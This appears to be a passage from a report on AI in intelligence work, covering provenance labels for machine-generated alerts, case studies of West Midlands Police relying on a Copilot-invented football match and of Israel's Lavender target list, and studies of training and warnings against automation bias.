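Prompts can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the finished text. "Why is the army preparing to attack?" assumes that an attack is being prepared, which is what a minister wants to find out. If that prompt produced a confident warning, a reviewer would have good reason to try one without the assumption, such as "What could explain these troop movements?" The log has to keep the answer and the model's version as well as the prompt, because repeating a prompt won't always reproduce the original answer.

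The researcher argues that it is difficult to say where generative AI's contribution ends, because it affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider. Suppose an analyst asks a model for five explanations of troop movements, rejects four and writes about the fifth in her own words. The model wrote none of the sentences, but if the true explanation was a sixth that the model left out and the analyst never thought of, the model had a large influence on the paper. A label based on who wrote each sentence would not reveal this influence, but a log of prompts and answers would at least show where the five explanations came from.

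Few ministers will want to read such a log, and they would need only a sentence such as "AI suggested the explanations considered here." The log would be more useful to an editor before publication or an inspector after a failure.

### What a provenance label is worth

A provenance label shows whether a person or a machine made a product, but not how often such products are wrong. The launcher detector's alerts were right about 9% of the time among ordinary vehicles and 92% of the time at a missile depot, but both sets would have the same "machine-generated" label. Distrusting everything with that label would not help a commander tell correct alerts from false ones.

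Even so, a label can be valuable. It warns the reader that no analyst has considered other explanations. If it names the model and version, it also helps the agency correct mistakes. Suppose engineers discover in March that a model has been classifying shadows on snow as aircraft since December. With good labels, the agency can find every affected product and warn its readers, which may otherwise be impossible.

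If agencies label only fully machine-generated products, readers may assume that a person did all the work on everything else. A minister used to seeing the label on satellite alerts could conclude that AI played no part in an unlabelled written assessment, when software might have translated the key intercept and drafted the main judgement.

### A more informative label

A label for the airfield alert could include the information that decides whether to trust it. The figures here are invented:

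| Item | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Made by | Software identified the aircraft and sent this alert. No analyst has checked it. |
| Record | Analysts checked 200 similar alerts afterwards and found 164 correct (82%). |
| Missed | In a separate test, it missed 12 of 100 bombers. |
| Conditions | Paved airfields in clear weather, April to June 2026. |
| Known gaps | Nobody has tested it on snow or against decoys. |
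| This image | Light snow, so the 82% may not apply. |
| Questions | The duty imagery analyst can examine the image within 20 minutes. |

The line about this image is the most important. A commander who saw only the 82% would probably trust the alert too much, because the figure comes from airfields without snow. An agency that can't compare each image with its test conditions might do better to leave the percentage out.

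The label also has to make clear what counts as correct. This alert reports six bombers. If 82% is the chance that the whole alert is right, the commander can use it directly. If it is the chance that each aircraft is a bomber, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are bombers is about 30% (0.82 to the sixth power). The errors are probably related, since all six aircraft are in the same light and snow, so the real chance would be between 30% and 82%.

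An analyst could produce the record by checking 200 alerts, which would take only about 17 hours at five minutes each. If the analyst picked them at random, the true rate would probably be between 76% and 87%. The sample should come from alerts the agency sent, because a developer's test images may be easier.

Written reports are harder to score because a paper can be right about the troop numbers and wrong about why the troops moved. An agency could describe what people checked in them, with a note such as "Analysts compared the four statements behind the main judgement with the original reports. Nobody checked the other 36." A minister could understand this note without knowing anything about language models.

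### Objections to saying more

The simplest objection to labels is that they would overload readers. At about 80 words each, like the sample, the labels on 200 alerts a day would take a commander about an hour to read. Most would be nearly identical, and the commander would soon stop reading them. Agencies could solve much of this by showing one line on most alerts, such as "Unchecked; about 82% correct in conditions like these", and adding a warning when an image falls outside the tested conditions.

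A detailed label could also draw too much attention to AI's part of the evidence. A minister who reads a satellite alert marked "82% correct" beside a human agent's report with no figure might rely on the alert because it has a number, or dismiss it because it is the only source with a stated error rate. Experiments with aircraft identification found that merely attributing advice to AI made little difference to how often people followed it, but those experiments did not include error rates. The fairest solution is to describe the agent's record too, and to put any note about AI beside the sentence it affects. If software translated one intercept out of 30, a warning at the top of the paper could make the minister doubt the other 29 for no reason.

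Informing an enemy is a more serious danger, since a hostile army could exploit the list of known gaps. The risk grows with the number of readers, and everyone who handled the data on intelligence systems could see the label in the Senate bill.

This is a good reason to keep the list of known gaps out of the label, but it does little to justify omitting everything else. The agency could still tell a commander that an image falls outside the tested conditions. An enemy who obtained that alert would learn about only one image, and would need many more alerts to work out the pattern. Concealing that a machine made the product protects even less, because NGA's director announced the practice at a public conference. ICD 505 allows agencies to withhold the notice altogether, though in most cases they could protect their methods by withholding only the details.

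### When there is no analyst

Martin describes intelligence as sense-making that decision-makers delegate. If that is right, a machine-generated product returns some of that work to them. The British proposals for explaining AI to decision-makers depend on an analyst who knows the tool's limits and takes them into account. So does the view that analysts should absorb uncertainty so that readers don't have to.

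An analyst who saw the airfield image before the commander might notice the snow and remember that the same air force put out plywood bombers last winter. She could look for fuel trucks near the aircraft, ask whether anyone had intercepted flight orders, and report that the shapes were "likely" to be bombers, with low confidence. If software sends the alert directly, the commander gets six shapes, a score of 0.87 and perhaps a label. Even the best label can only describe how the system performs in general, so it cannot replace the analyst's knowledge of this airfield.

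It is also unclear who would answer for a mistake. ICD 505 makes intelligence staff responsible for analysis and decisions based on AI. But if nobody analysed the image, the nearest thing to a responsible person is whoever approved the system, who has never seen the alert. The contact on the Senate's proposed label could have the same limitation, since an AI officer can explain how often the detector is wrong without knowing whether these six shapes are bombers. ICD 505 also requires that staff be able to challenge and reject AI findings, but they can't if the software sends the alert before they see it.

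When he announced the label, Whitworth said that a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and safety of navigation. He did not explain how NGA decides which products can go out unchecked, and that decision probably affects readers more than the wording of the label does.

There are good reasons to send some products without waiting for an analyst. NGA has far more images than its staff can examine, and a missile launcher may drive away before anyone examines the image that shows it. An unchecked alert with a clear label is good enough if the commander only has to send a drone for a second look, because a false alarm wastes only a flight. If the commander is considering a strike on the airfield, it is almost always worth waiting the 20 minutes the duty analyst needs to look at the image.

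## Case reports: an invented football match and a target list with a known error rate

In October 2025 a local committee in Birmingham banned supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's written evidence mentioned an earlier match that never took place, an error that came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Two inquiries later obtained the letters, reports and recordings, so outsiders can see roughly what each reader knew and when.

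The committee was a safety advisory group, where a council, the police and other bodies discuss the safety of an event. Birmingham City Council had final responsibility because it issued the safety certificate. The group and its chair were therefore the decision-makers, and the force's letters and briefings were the intelligence products they relied on.

*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) draws on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. Cooke wrote it as chief inspector of constabulary, the official who inspects police forces. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee questioned the force twice and saw some of its evidence in confidence for their report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

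### The ban came before the invented match

The police at first planned for away fans to attend. They changed their minds after reading official Dutch reports and talking to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The force briefs the group orally |
| 10 October | A police commander sends the chair a letter with false claims about Amsterdam, some of the letter's information coming from an AI search |
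| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group advises Aston Villa to give Maccabi fans no tickets |
| 24 October | The group meets to reconsider, with a written police report that includes the invented match |
| 6 November | The match takes place without away fans |
| 1 December | The chief constable tells MPs that the invented match did not come from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells MPs that the force does not use AI |
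| 12 January | He writes to correct this |

The group decided on the ban eight days before it met to discuss the report, so the invented match did not lead to the original decision. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), said the briefing presented on 24 October had "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans, but that can be true only of the decision to keep the ban.

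The sentence about the match also gave no reason for a ban. It said only that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham on 9 November 2023, and did not mention any trouble. For anyone who believed the match had happened, the obvious next step was to ask the police in London how it had gone, which would have exposed the mistake.

AI more plausibly influenced the ban through the letter of 10 October. The day before, the chair had asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans. The commander replied that people had been "thrown into the river" in Amsterdam and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search, but did not say which parts. Some AI-sourced material therefore reached the chair six days before the ban.

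Officers did not repeat the letter's errors at the meeting on 16 October. Cooke still thinks the commanders would have had the errors in mind when they decided what to recommend. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the errors mattered.

The ban might well have happened without AI. On 8 October, two days before the letter, the national football policing unit told the Home Office that the working assumption was already that no away fans would attend. The force also had real grounds for concern. It had high-confidence intelligence about local tension, including a call for people to "arm themselves", and it remembered serious disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. Dutch police confirmed saying they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, though they blamed both sides for the violence.

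However, the force's view of what happened in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for its recommendation, and Copilot supplied claims about those events. Neither inquiry gives the date of the searches. If someone ran them before 8 October, they could have helped form the force's view as well as support it.

### Which errors came from AI

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report for the 24 October meeting. The last column combines his findings with those of the Home Affairs Committee.

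| Claim in the report | What the evidence showed | Published origin |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
| 5,000 police officers were deployed in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200 | A "professional assumption", according to the chief constable |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to Israel's armed forces | The force ran several sources together and stated the result as fact | Unclear |
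| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential areas | Unclear |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags | Unclear |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver | Unclear |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group | Unclear |
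| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss | Unclear |

Only the invented match has been publicly and specifically traced to AI. However, the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. AI therefore probably caused more than one of the eight errors, but it would be wrong to call all eight AI hallucinations.

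The figure of 5,000 officers looks like a human mistake. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when talking about a match in Paris. The force's records of the conversation gave about 2,000 for Amsterdam, as did the letter of 10 October. Two weeks later, the written report gave the figure as 5,000. The chair had received both the letter and the report, and could have found the contradiction by comparing them, without knowing anything about AI or Amsterdam.

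All seven errors about Amsterdam exaggerated the disorder or the Maccabi fans' part in it. If each error had been equally likely to exaggerate or understate, the chance of all seven exaggerating would have been 1 in 128. Cooke listed only some of the inaccuracies, so the sample may be skewed, but the pattern fits his conclusion that confirmation bias affected the force's assessment. Officers expected the fans to be dangerous and too readily accepted evidence that they were. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent played a part.

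Confirmation bias can also affect AI's answers if people type leading questions such as "What violence did Maccabi fans commit in Amsterdam?" Neither inquiry published the prompts, so we can't tell whether this happened. But someone who reads an answer that fits the office's view has little reason to check it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The force also misled its readers by omission. It knew of threats against Maccabi fans, but its evidence to the group concentrated on the threat those fans posed. Correcting all eight inaccuracies could still have left the group with a distorted picture.

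Careful investigators can disagree about what counts as an error. Cooke concluded that the commander's oral briefing on 7 October was not materially inaccurate. The Home Affairs Committee objected that, at that meeting, the force had told the group that Jewish community groups were among those with concerns. The police had consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, but its representative had warned them that he did not speak for the local community. AI did not cause that mistake, so a check confined to AI-generated text would have missed it.

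### Checks that should have caught the errors

The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Restrictions on AI use are hard to enforce because AI is now part of ordinary office software and search engines, and staff may not think of a search as "using AI". The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). But if the original search was already unauthorised, another ban will help little unless someone also checks where the facts in a report come from.

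Information for a police operation is supposed to go through the force's intelligence structure, where staff can assess the source and compare it with other material. Cooke found that some of the information in the written report had bypassed this structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. It also gave the group sensitive material that it should have removed, and someone then leaked the report to the press.

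We can't know whether the intelligence unit would have caught every error. The invented match would have been easy to catch, since anyone could have checked a list of fixtures. Checking what Dutch police had said was harder, because nobody recorded the video meeting on 1 October and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email.

The force also commissioned a review of its intelligence and decisions from the national football policing unit, which completed it on 21 October. The written report for the 24 October meeting is dated 23 October, so the reviewers could not have examined the finished version.

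The advisory group was the last check before the decision. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that members had to ask for further justification afterwards. The events in Amsterdam were on public record, and members could have compared the force's account with official Dutch reports. Cooke puts more of the blame on the police, who sent an unusually large and senior delegation and argued so strongly that members had little choice but to agree.

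Both criticisms are fair, though the chair did ask for a clearer rationale before the ban, and later for written information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" placed on it. Each request led to a document with more false claims than the briefing before it. These requests gave the force a reason to collect more claims that supported its view. The chair might have learned more by asking for the source of each important claim and for the strongest evidence against a ban.

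Having contradictory evidence does not always lead decision-makers to question intelligence either. On 1 December the elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, told MPs he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the force's account.

### The chief constable's denials

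Someone at the most senior level of the force had approved the report. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, had read it but hadn't done the research, and he had to defend it to MPs.

On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford about the invented match. He said that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and had established that the match came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to say that it had come from Copilot, and apologised.

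The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. But others in the force knew by then, and the MPs, who had asked him directly about AI five weeks before that hearing, criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

Another official could easily make the same mistake. An official who says "We do not use AI" may be describing the force's policy accurately but be wrong about what its staff did. Asking whether anyone used AI also relies on staff knowing, remembering and admitting that they did. Asking "Which page says that this match took place?" is safer, because no honest answer could have supported the claim, whether the search was on social media, Google or Copilot.

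### What the later inquiries added

Guildford retired in January 2026. The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reports that the police and crime commissioner then referred him to the watchdog. On 19 January IOPC (2026) announced an independent investigation into the role of the force's officers and staff.

By August the IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. It found indications that Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct, and told two other senior officers that it was investigating them for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to make sure that others had scrutinised such an influential document. These are allegations, and the IOPC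 has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

How it divides responsibility will matter beyond this case. If only the person who typed the query faces a penalty, senior readers will learn that they can safely approve a document without asking about its sources. Holding the chief constable to account as well would give them a reason to ask.

The inspectorate's final report came out in September 2026. According to Police Professional, it recommends that chief constables apply robust quality checks to AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments. It also says members of advisory groups should declare where they have used AI and always have a person verify AI-generated material.

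The second recommendation would help a group like Birmingham's only if the police knew they had something to declare. In October 2025 the force's leaders might have sincerely declared that nobody had used AI. Verification, unlike a declaration, works regardless of where a claim came from.

The guidance for advisory groups was already being rewritten. In *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update*, Crabb (2026) listed the main changes in May, including new training for chairs, declarations of political interests and a process for escalating difficult decisions, but the list did not mention AI. Crabb gave September 2026 as the publication date, but the inspectorate's report that month asked for revised guidance, now covering AI, by the end of the year.

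### Lavender, a list of names in Gaza

In the West Midlands case, readers did not know that AI had contributed to what they read. Reporting on Lavender, an Israeli military system, describes officers who knew that AI had produced a target list and knew roughly how often it was wrong.

Yuval Abraham described the system in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

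According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that about 90% had a link to Hamas. The army then approved widespread use of the lists for air strikes. Officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong, but no longer had to examine why the system had chosen someone. One source spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

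The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it was permissible to attack. It added that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

How many of the list's errors remained depends on what those examinations involved, and a rule requiring an independent check does not show that people carried it out properly. If analysts investigated each name before a strike, a list that was 90% correct would be a good source of leads, and we could infer little from its 10% error rate about who died. If the examination took 20 seconds and only established the target's sex, almost all the errors would have remained.

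Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. In April 2024 the Guardian described a recording of a 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He said the military had used a machine-learning tool in Gaza in 2021 to find people who resembled known members of armed groups. This is hard to reconcile with a denial that the military had any such system. But he also said that people made the decisions, and a lecture from before the war can't show how carefully they checked names during it.

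In December 2024 the New York Times reported that Israel had loosened its rules at the start of the war, allowing officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. Abraham's sources had given a similar limit for strikes on junior militants. The agreement between the two accounts makes his sources more credible in general, but it does not confirm the 10% error rate.

### What the 10% figure leaves out

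Suppose that staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors. If they chose the names at random, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 14%. On a list of 37,000 names, about 2,600 to 5,200 people would be wrongly marked. This range covers only the uncertainty from the sample size and assumes that the checkers were always right.

An average error rate also hides differences between names. If 4% of the 20,000 highest-scored names were wrong and 17% of the other 17,000 were wrong, the overall rate would be 10%, but an officer working through the lower-scored names should expect about one in six to be wrong. If commanders run short of targets and lower the threshold, the added names will probably have an even higher error rate. Abraham's sources said that the threshold and the definition of a Hamas operative changed.

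The error rate depends on what counts as a link to Hamas. Hamas governed Gaza, so a link to it could mean being a fighter, a police officer or a civil servant. According to one of Abraham's sources, the people who trained the system used a loose definition and included civil defence workers among the examples. If 270 of the 300 people in the sample had a link to Hamas but 30 of those 270 were police officers or clerks, only 240 would be fighters. Counting only fighters as correct would raise the error rate from 10% to 20%, with the same names and evidence.

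It is also unclear what the checkers compared the names with. If they used the same phone records and databases as the software, they measured how often their judgments matched its output. Both could wrongly identify a man as a militant because he had bought a militant's old phone.

A correct name is also only one of the things that must be right before a strike. Suppose 90% of the names are right and the target is at home in 90% of strikes. If the two are independent, only 81% of strikes reach the right person. The 10% figure also does not count family members and neighbours, whom a strike may kill even when the name and address are correct.

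The reported check took place about two weeks into the war. People then fled their homes in large numbers, shared phones and lost contact with relatives, all of which would change the patterns the software relied on. Only a new sample could have shown how much the error rate had changed.

Despite these gaps, the 10% figure was informative enough to influence a decision. Anyone who struck a target that was 90% likely to be correctly identified was treating killing the wrong person as at most nine times as bad as letting a militant escape, even before counting bystanders. Few commanders would want to defend that ratio in public, and it is not obvious from the 10% figure.

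Decision-makers could also have had each name checked more thoroughly, instead of accepting or rejecting the list as a whole. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, which a team of 100 could finish in 16 eight-hour days. The number of names alone therefore did not make a proper check impossible, although some targets would have moved by then and 20 minutes might not have been enough for the difficult cases.

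### Whether knowing about the AI helps

A provenance label might have helped in Birmingham. If the West Ham sentence had been marked "from a Copilot search, not checked", almost any reader would have looked the match up or deleted the sentence. But the people who ran the searches would have had to add the label, and senior officers did not know that any of the material had come from Copilot.

The same label would have added nothing for the officers in Abraham's account, who already knew that the list came from software and had an error rate for it. If their account is right, the 90% figure reduced scrutiny, because the army treated it as permission to stop examining each case. This differs from ordinary automation bias because the lack of checking was a policy, and a sceptical officer with 20 seconds for each name could have done little about it.

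An error rate therefore needs to come with a rule about how the output may be used. An army could allow its staff to use a list with 10% errors to choose whom to investigate but not whom to strike. A police force could allow officers to use an AI assistant's search result as a lead, but not to include it in a report until someone has found the original source. Officials can follow such rules without knowing how the software works, and investigators can later check whether they followed them.

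### What case reports can establish

The evidence is much stronger for the West Midlands case than for Lavender. Inspectors and MPs could read the West Midlands documents and watch recordings of the meetings, and the chief constable eventually admitted the use of Copilot. The account of Lavender rests mainly on anonymous officers whose claims the military disputes. They describe the system in detail, but outsiders cannot examine the sample, the list or the records of individual strikes.

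A well-documented case can show that something is possible and how it happened. The Birmingham case shows that a false statement from a commercial AI assistant can pass through a large police force and reach the people who decide on a public event. The case also disproves some reassuring assumptions, such as that senior officers will know when their staff have used AI.

Neither case shows how often such failures happen. Suppose police forces produce 1,000 AI-assisted reports in a year, 20 contain a serious AI error, and outsiders discover two of those. The public will hear about the two failures but not about the 980 reports without a serious error. People who judged by the news would think AI far more dangerous than it is, while anyone who assumed the two known failures were the only ones would underestimate the error rate by a factor of ten.

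Secrecy makes the second mistake more likely in intelligence work. The invented match came to light after the report leaked, and football results are public. If Copilot had invented a remark by an informant, neither journalists nor MPs could have looked it up. Known cases therefore include too large a share of errors about public facts, while errors about secret ones may go undiscovered for years. Agencies also have reasons to publicise their successes, but they choose which ones, so those accounts can't supply the missing rate.

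Investigators who start from a failure can also mistake common habits for its cause. Poor notes and deferential committees may be just as common at events that go well. One way to check is to look at places where nothing went wrong, and Cooke planned fieldwork in six other police forces as part of the wider inspection. According to Police Professional, the inspection's final report found that advisory groups varied greatly across the country and that guidance and training did not prepare police commanders well for working with them. Some of the weaknesses in Birmingham therefore probably also existed in other forces, where they had not led to a scandal.

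To estimate how often AI errors reach decision-makers, a force would have to draw reports at random, including those nobody has complained about, and trace their main claims to the original sources. The sample should include reports whose writers say they did not use AI, because a sample limited to reports with declared AI use would have missed the West Midlands report with the invented match.

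## Training and institutional practice: what has been tried and what works

Random checks of finished reports show how many errors got through. Training is meant to help people catch more of them beforehand. Governments have started a lot of AI training since 2024, but most of it is for people who write intelligence or use AI tools, and very little is for the decision-makers who read the results.

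### Who gets trained, and in what

The firmest training requirement applies to American analysts. ICD 203 already required agencies to train them in the analytic standards every year. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) now requires this to be "a dedicated, stand-alone training" that also teaches analysts how to report bias or political pressure. The law also requires five agencies, including NGA, to run a survey on bias among staff who produce intelligence, at least once a year for two years. These surveys will show what staff think of the products, but not how often the products were right.

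NGA has gone further, with training on AI itself. Whitworth said in 2024 that the agency had new responsible-AI training for everyone who codes or uses its models, GovCIO reported. A commander who only receives alerts from the models may not count as a user, and so may not get the training.

Commanders will get some AI training under another section of the 2026 defence act, which adds AI to the Pentagon's cybersecurity training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) gives the deadline as one year after enactment, which is 18 December 2026. But the training covers AI-related cyber threats, so an officer could complete it without learning why most alerts for a rare target are false.

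The Pentagon also offers free training in the chatbots on its GenAI.mil platform. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, telling all staff that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day". The Pentagon says the training is designed to "build confidence in using AI". The aircraft experiments suggested that confidence is a risky goal unless the course also covers errors.

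Members of Congress also read intelligence, and the House of Representatives has had an AI Center since 2024 that offers guidance and training to members and staff, according to the Committee on House Administration. At a House hearing, a speaker described a plan to give House offices licences and training for Microsoft Copilot, the assistant that produced the invented football match in Birmingham.

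Elected politicians can be required to take training, although neither of these two House examples covers AI. The Committee on House Administration considered a resolution requiring every member to complete workplace rights training within a set time. FastDemocracy's *HRes 1237* (2026) tracks a proposal to require counterintelligence training for some members. The proposal went to committee in April and has no later action recorded.

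In Britain, Civil Service World's *All civil servants to get AI training* reported a programme for autumn 2025 that would teach officials to use AI to "drive innovation" and remove unnecessary processes. A new National School of Government and Public Services, launched in October 2026, offers practical AI training to every civil servant, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) learning and development*. Officials had doubts about the earlier plans; PoliticsHome's *Nearly Half Of Civil Servants Doubt They Will Get Proper Training* (2025) described a union survey in which 49% were not confident of getting the training they needed. These schemes reach the people who run ministers' offices but not ministers themselves, who are not civil servants.

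The table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France did not cover how to read intelligence products. There is also no public sign that the American or British programmes have tested whether their graduates catch more AI errors.

### Whether courses work

The best evidence that a short course can improve judgement comes from forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The organisers gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in probability, including how to start from the base rate. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters' in each of four years. If an untrained forecaster scored 0.20, a trained one would score about 0.18.

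The gain was small, but the course required few resources. The volunteers also practised on many questions and saw their scores, which few ministers do, and the course taught forecasting rather than how to judge a machine's output.

Doctors can still be misled by AI's mistakes after 20 hours of AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed that much training, including in how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

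The physicians who got only sound advice scored 84.9%, and those who got flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on those three cases, it lowered them by about 28 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Untrained physicians might, for example, have lost 40 points. But an official who has taken a two-day course should not assume it offers much protection.

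*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports another experiment, this one with a comparison group. People ranked items for a survival scenario with an AI assistant's help, and a lesson in AI literacy made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final rankings.

In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults, 592 of whom were included in the analysis. Their main measure was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT health questions. This does not show whether the materials reduced errors, because someone can intend to be careful and still believe a wrong answer.

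*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in the control group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, so the role-play apparently did not cause the drop. It may have happened because both groups had heard about AI's limitations.

### Whether warnings work

Warnings are easy to add, but they made little difference in one experiment. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three ambiguous cases, then showed them an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT. Students changed their minds 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. They were already giving the advice little weight, so a warning may have more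 effect on readers who initially trust the AI.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, researchers gave some participants a warning about AI as a source, stronger than a simple disclaimer, before they read misinformation. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not reduce the misinformation's influence on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer did not help either.

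The most encouraging result is that a short notice roughly halved how much a chatbot changed people's political views. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Some first read a notice explaining that such systems can be told to persuade and may present only one side. The absolute effect was small, about two points on a 100-point scale, and the notice did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

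This notice may have worked better because it described a particular trick that readers could look for. But the chatbot always tried to persuade, so resistance always counted as success. The experiments cannot show whether warned readers would also resist a sound argument. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, which make up most of an intelligence product.

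Teaching people to resist AI advice can make them less accurate when the system is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. About two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants responded correctly in 63.9% of trials, but would have been correct in 75% if they had always accepted the advice.

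Changing how the system presented its advice altered how often people followed it, but barely improved their ability to tell good advice from bad:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interface | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| Another interface | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

The second group did better mainly because it trusted a fairly good system more. An agency that judged a course or a screen design by the overall score alone could easily mistake a change in trust for a gain in understanding.

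### Practice with a system that fails

People who see only a system's successes have no chance to learn where it fails. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

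| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The experiment had no group that saw early failures, so it does not show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed. But a supplier's demonstration usually resembles those first ten cases, so a minister who has seen only the demonstration is badly prepared for errors.

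Showing people an AI failure can also reduce their trust too much. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust because of AI errors, some of them after seeing a single example in the survey. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." More often, participants said they trusted AI in general but stayed critical. One trusted it fully when a mistake would not matter and 70–80% when it would. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether anyone became better at spotting errors.

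A sensible exercise would therefore mix right and wrong outputs in realistic proportions and tell people after each one whether they had judged it correctly. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then worked with a chatbot. An agency could build an exercise for officials from old alerts whose outcomes it knows. Twenty alerts at one minute each would fit into half an hour.

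### Deciding first, and help at the moment of use

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of forcing people to think, using an experiment with 199 participants. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem if the user is a minister who can refuse to use them.

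The students in Kıyak and colleagues' trial also answered first and rarely changed their minds. But all of them answered first, so the trial can't show that the order made the difference.

Decision-makers should keep their first judgement hidden from the AI. In the survival-ranking experiment, people who began with better rankings got better advice, and the assistant repeated some of the users' mistakes back to them. A minister who tells an assistant "I think they are about to attack" and then asks for its assessment may get the same view back.

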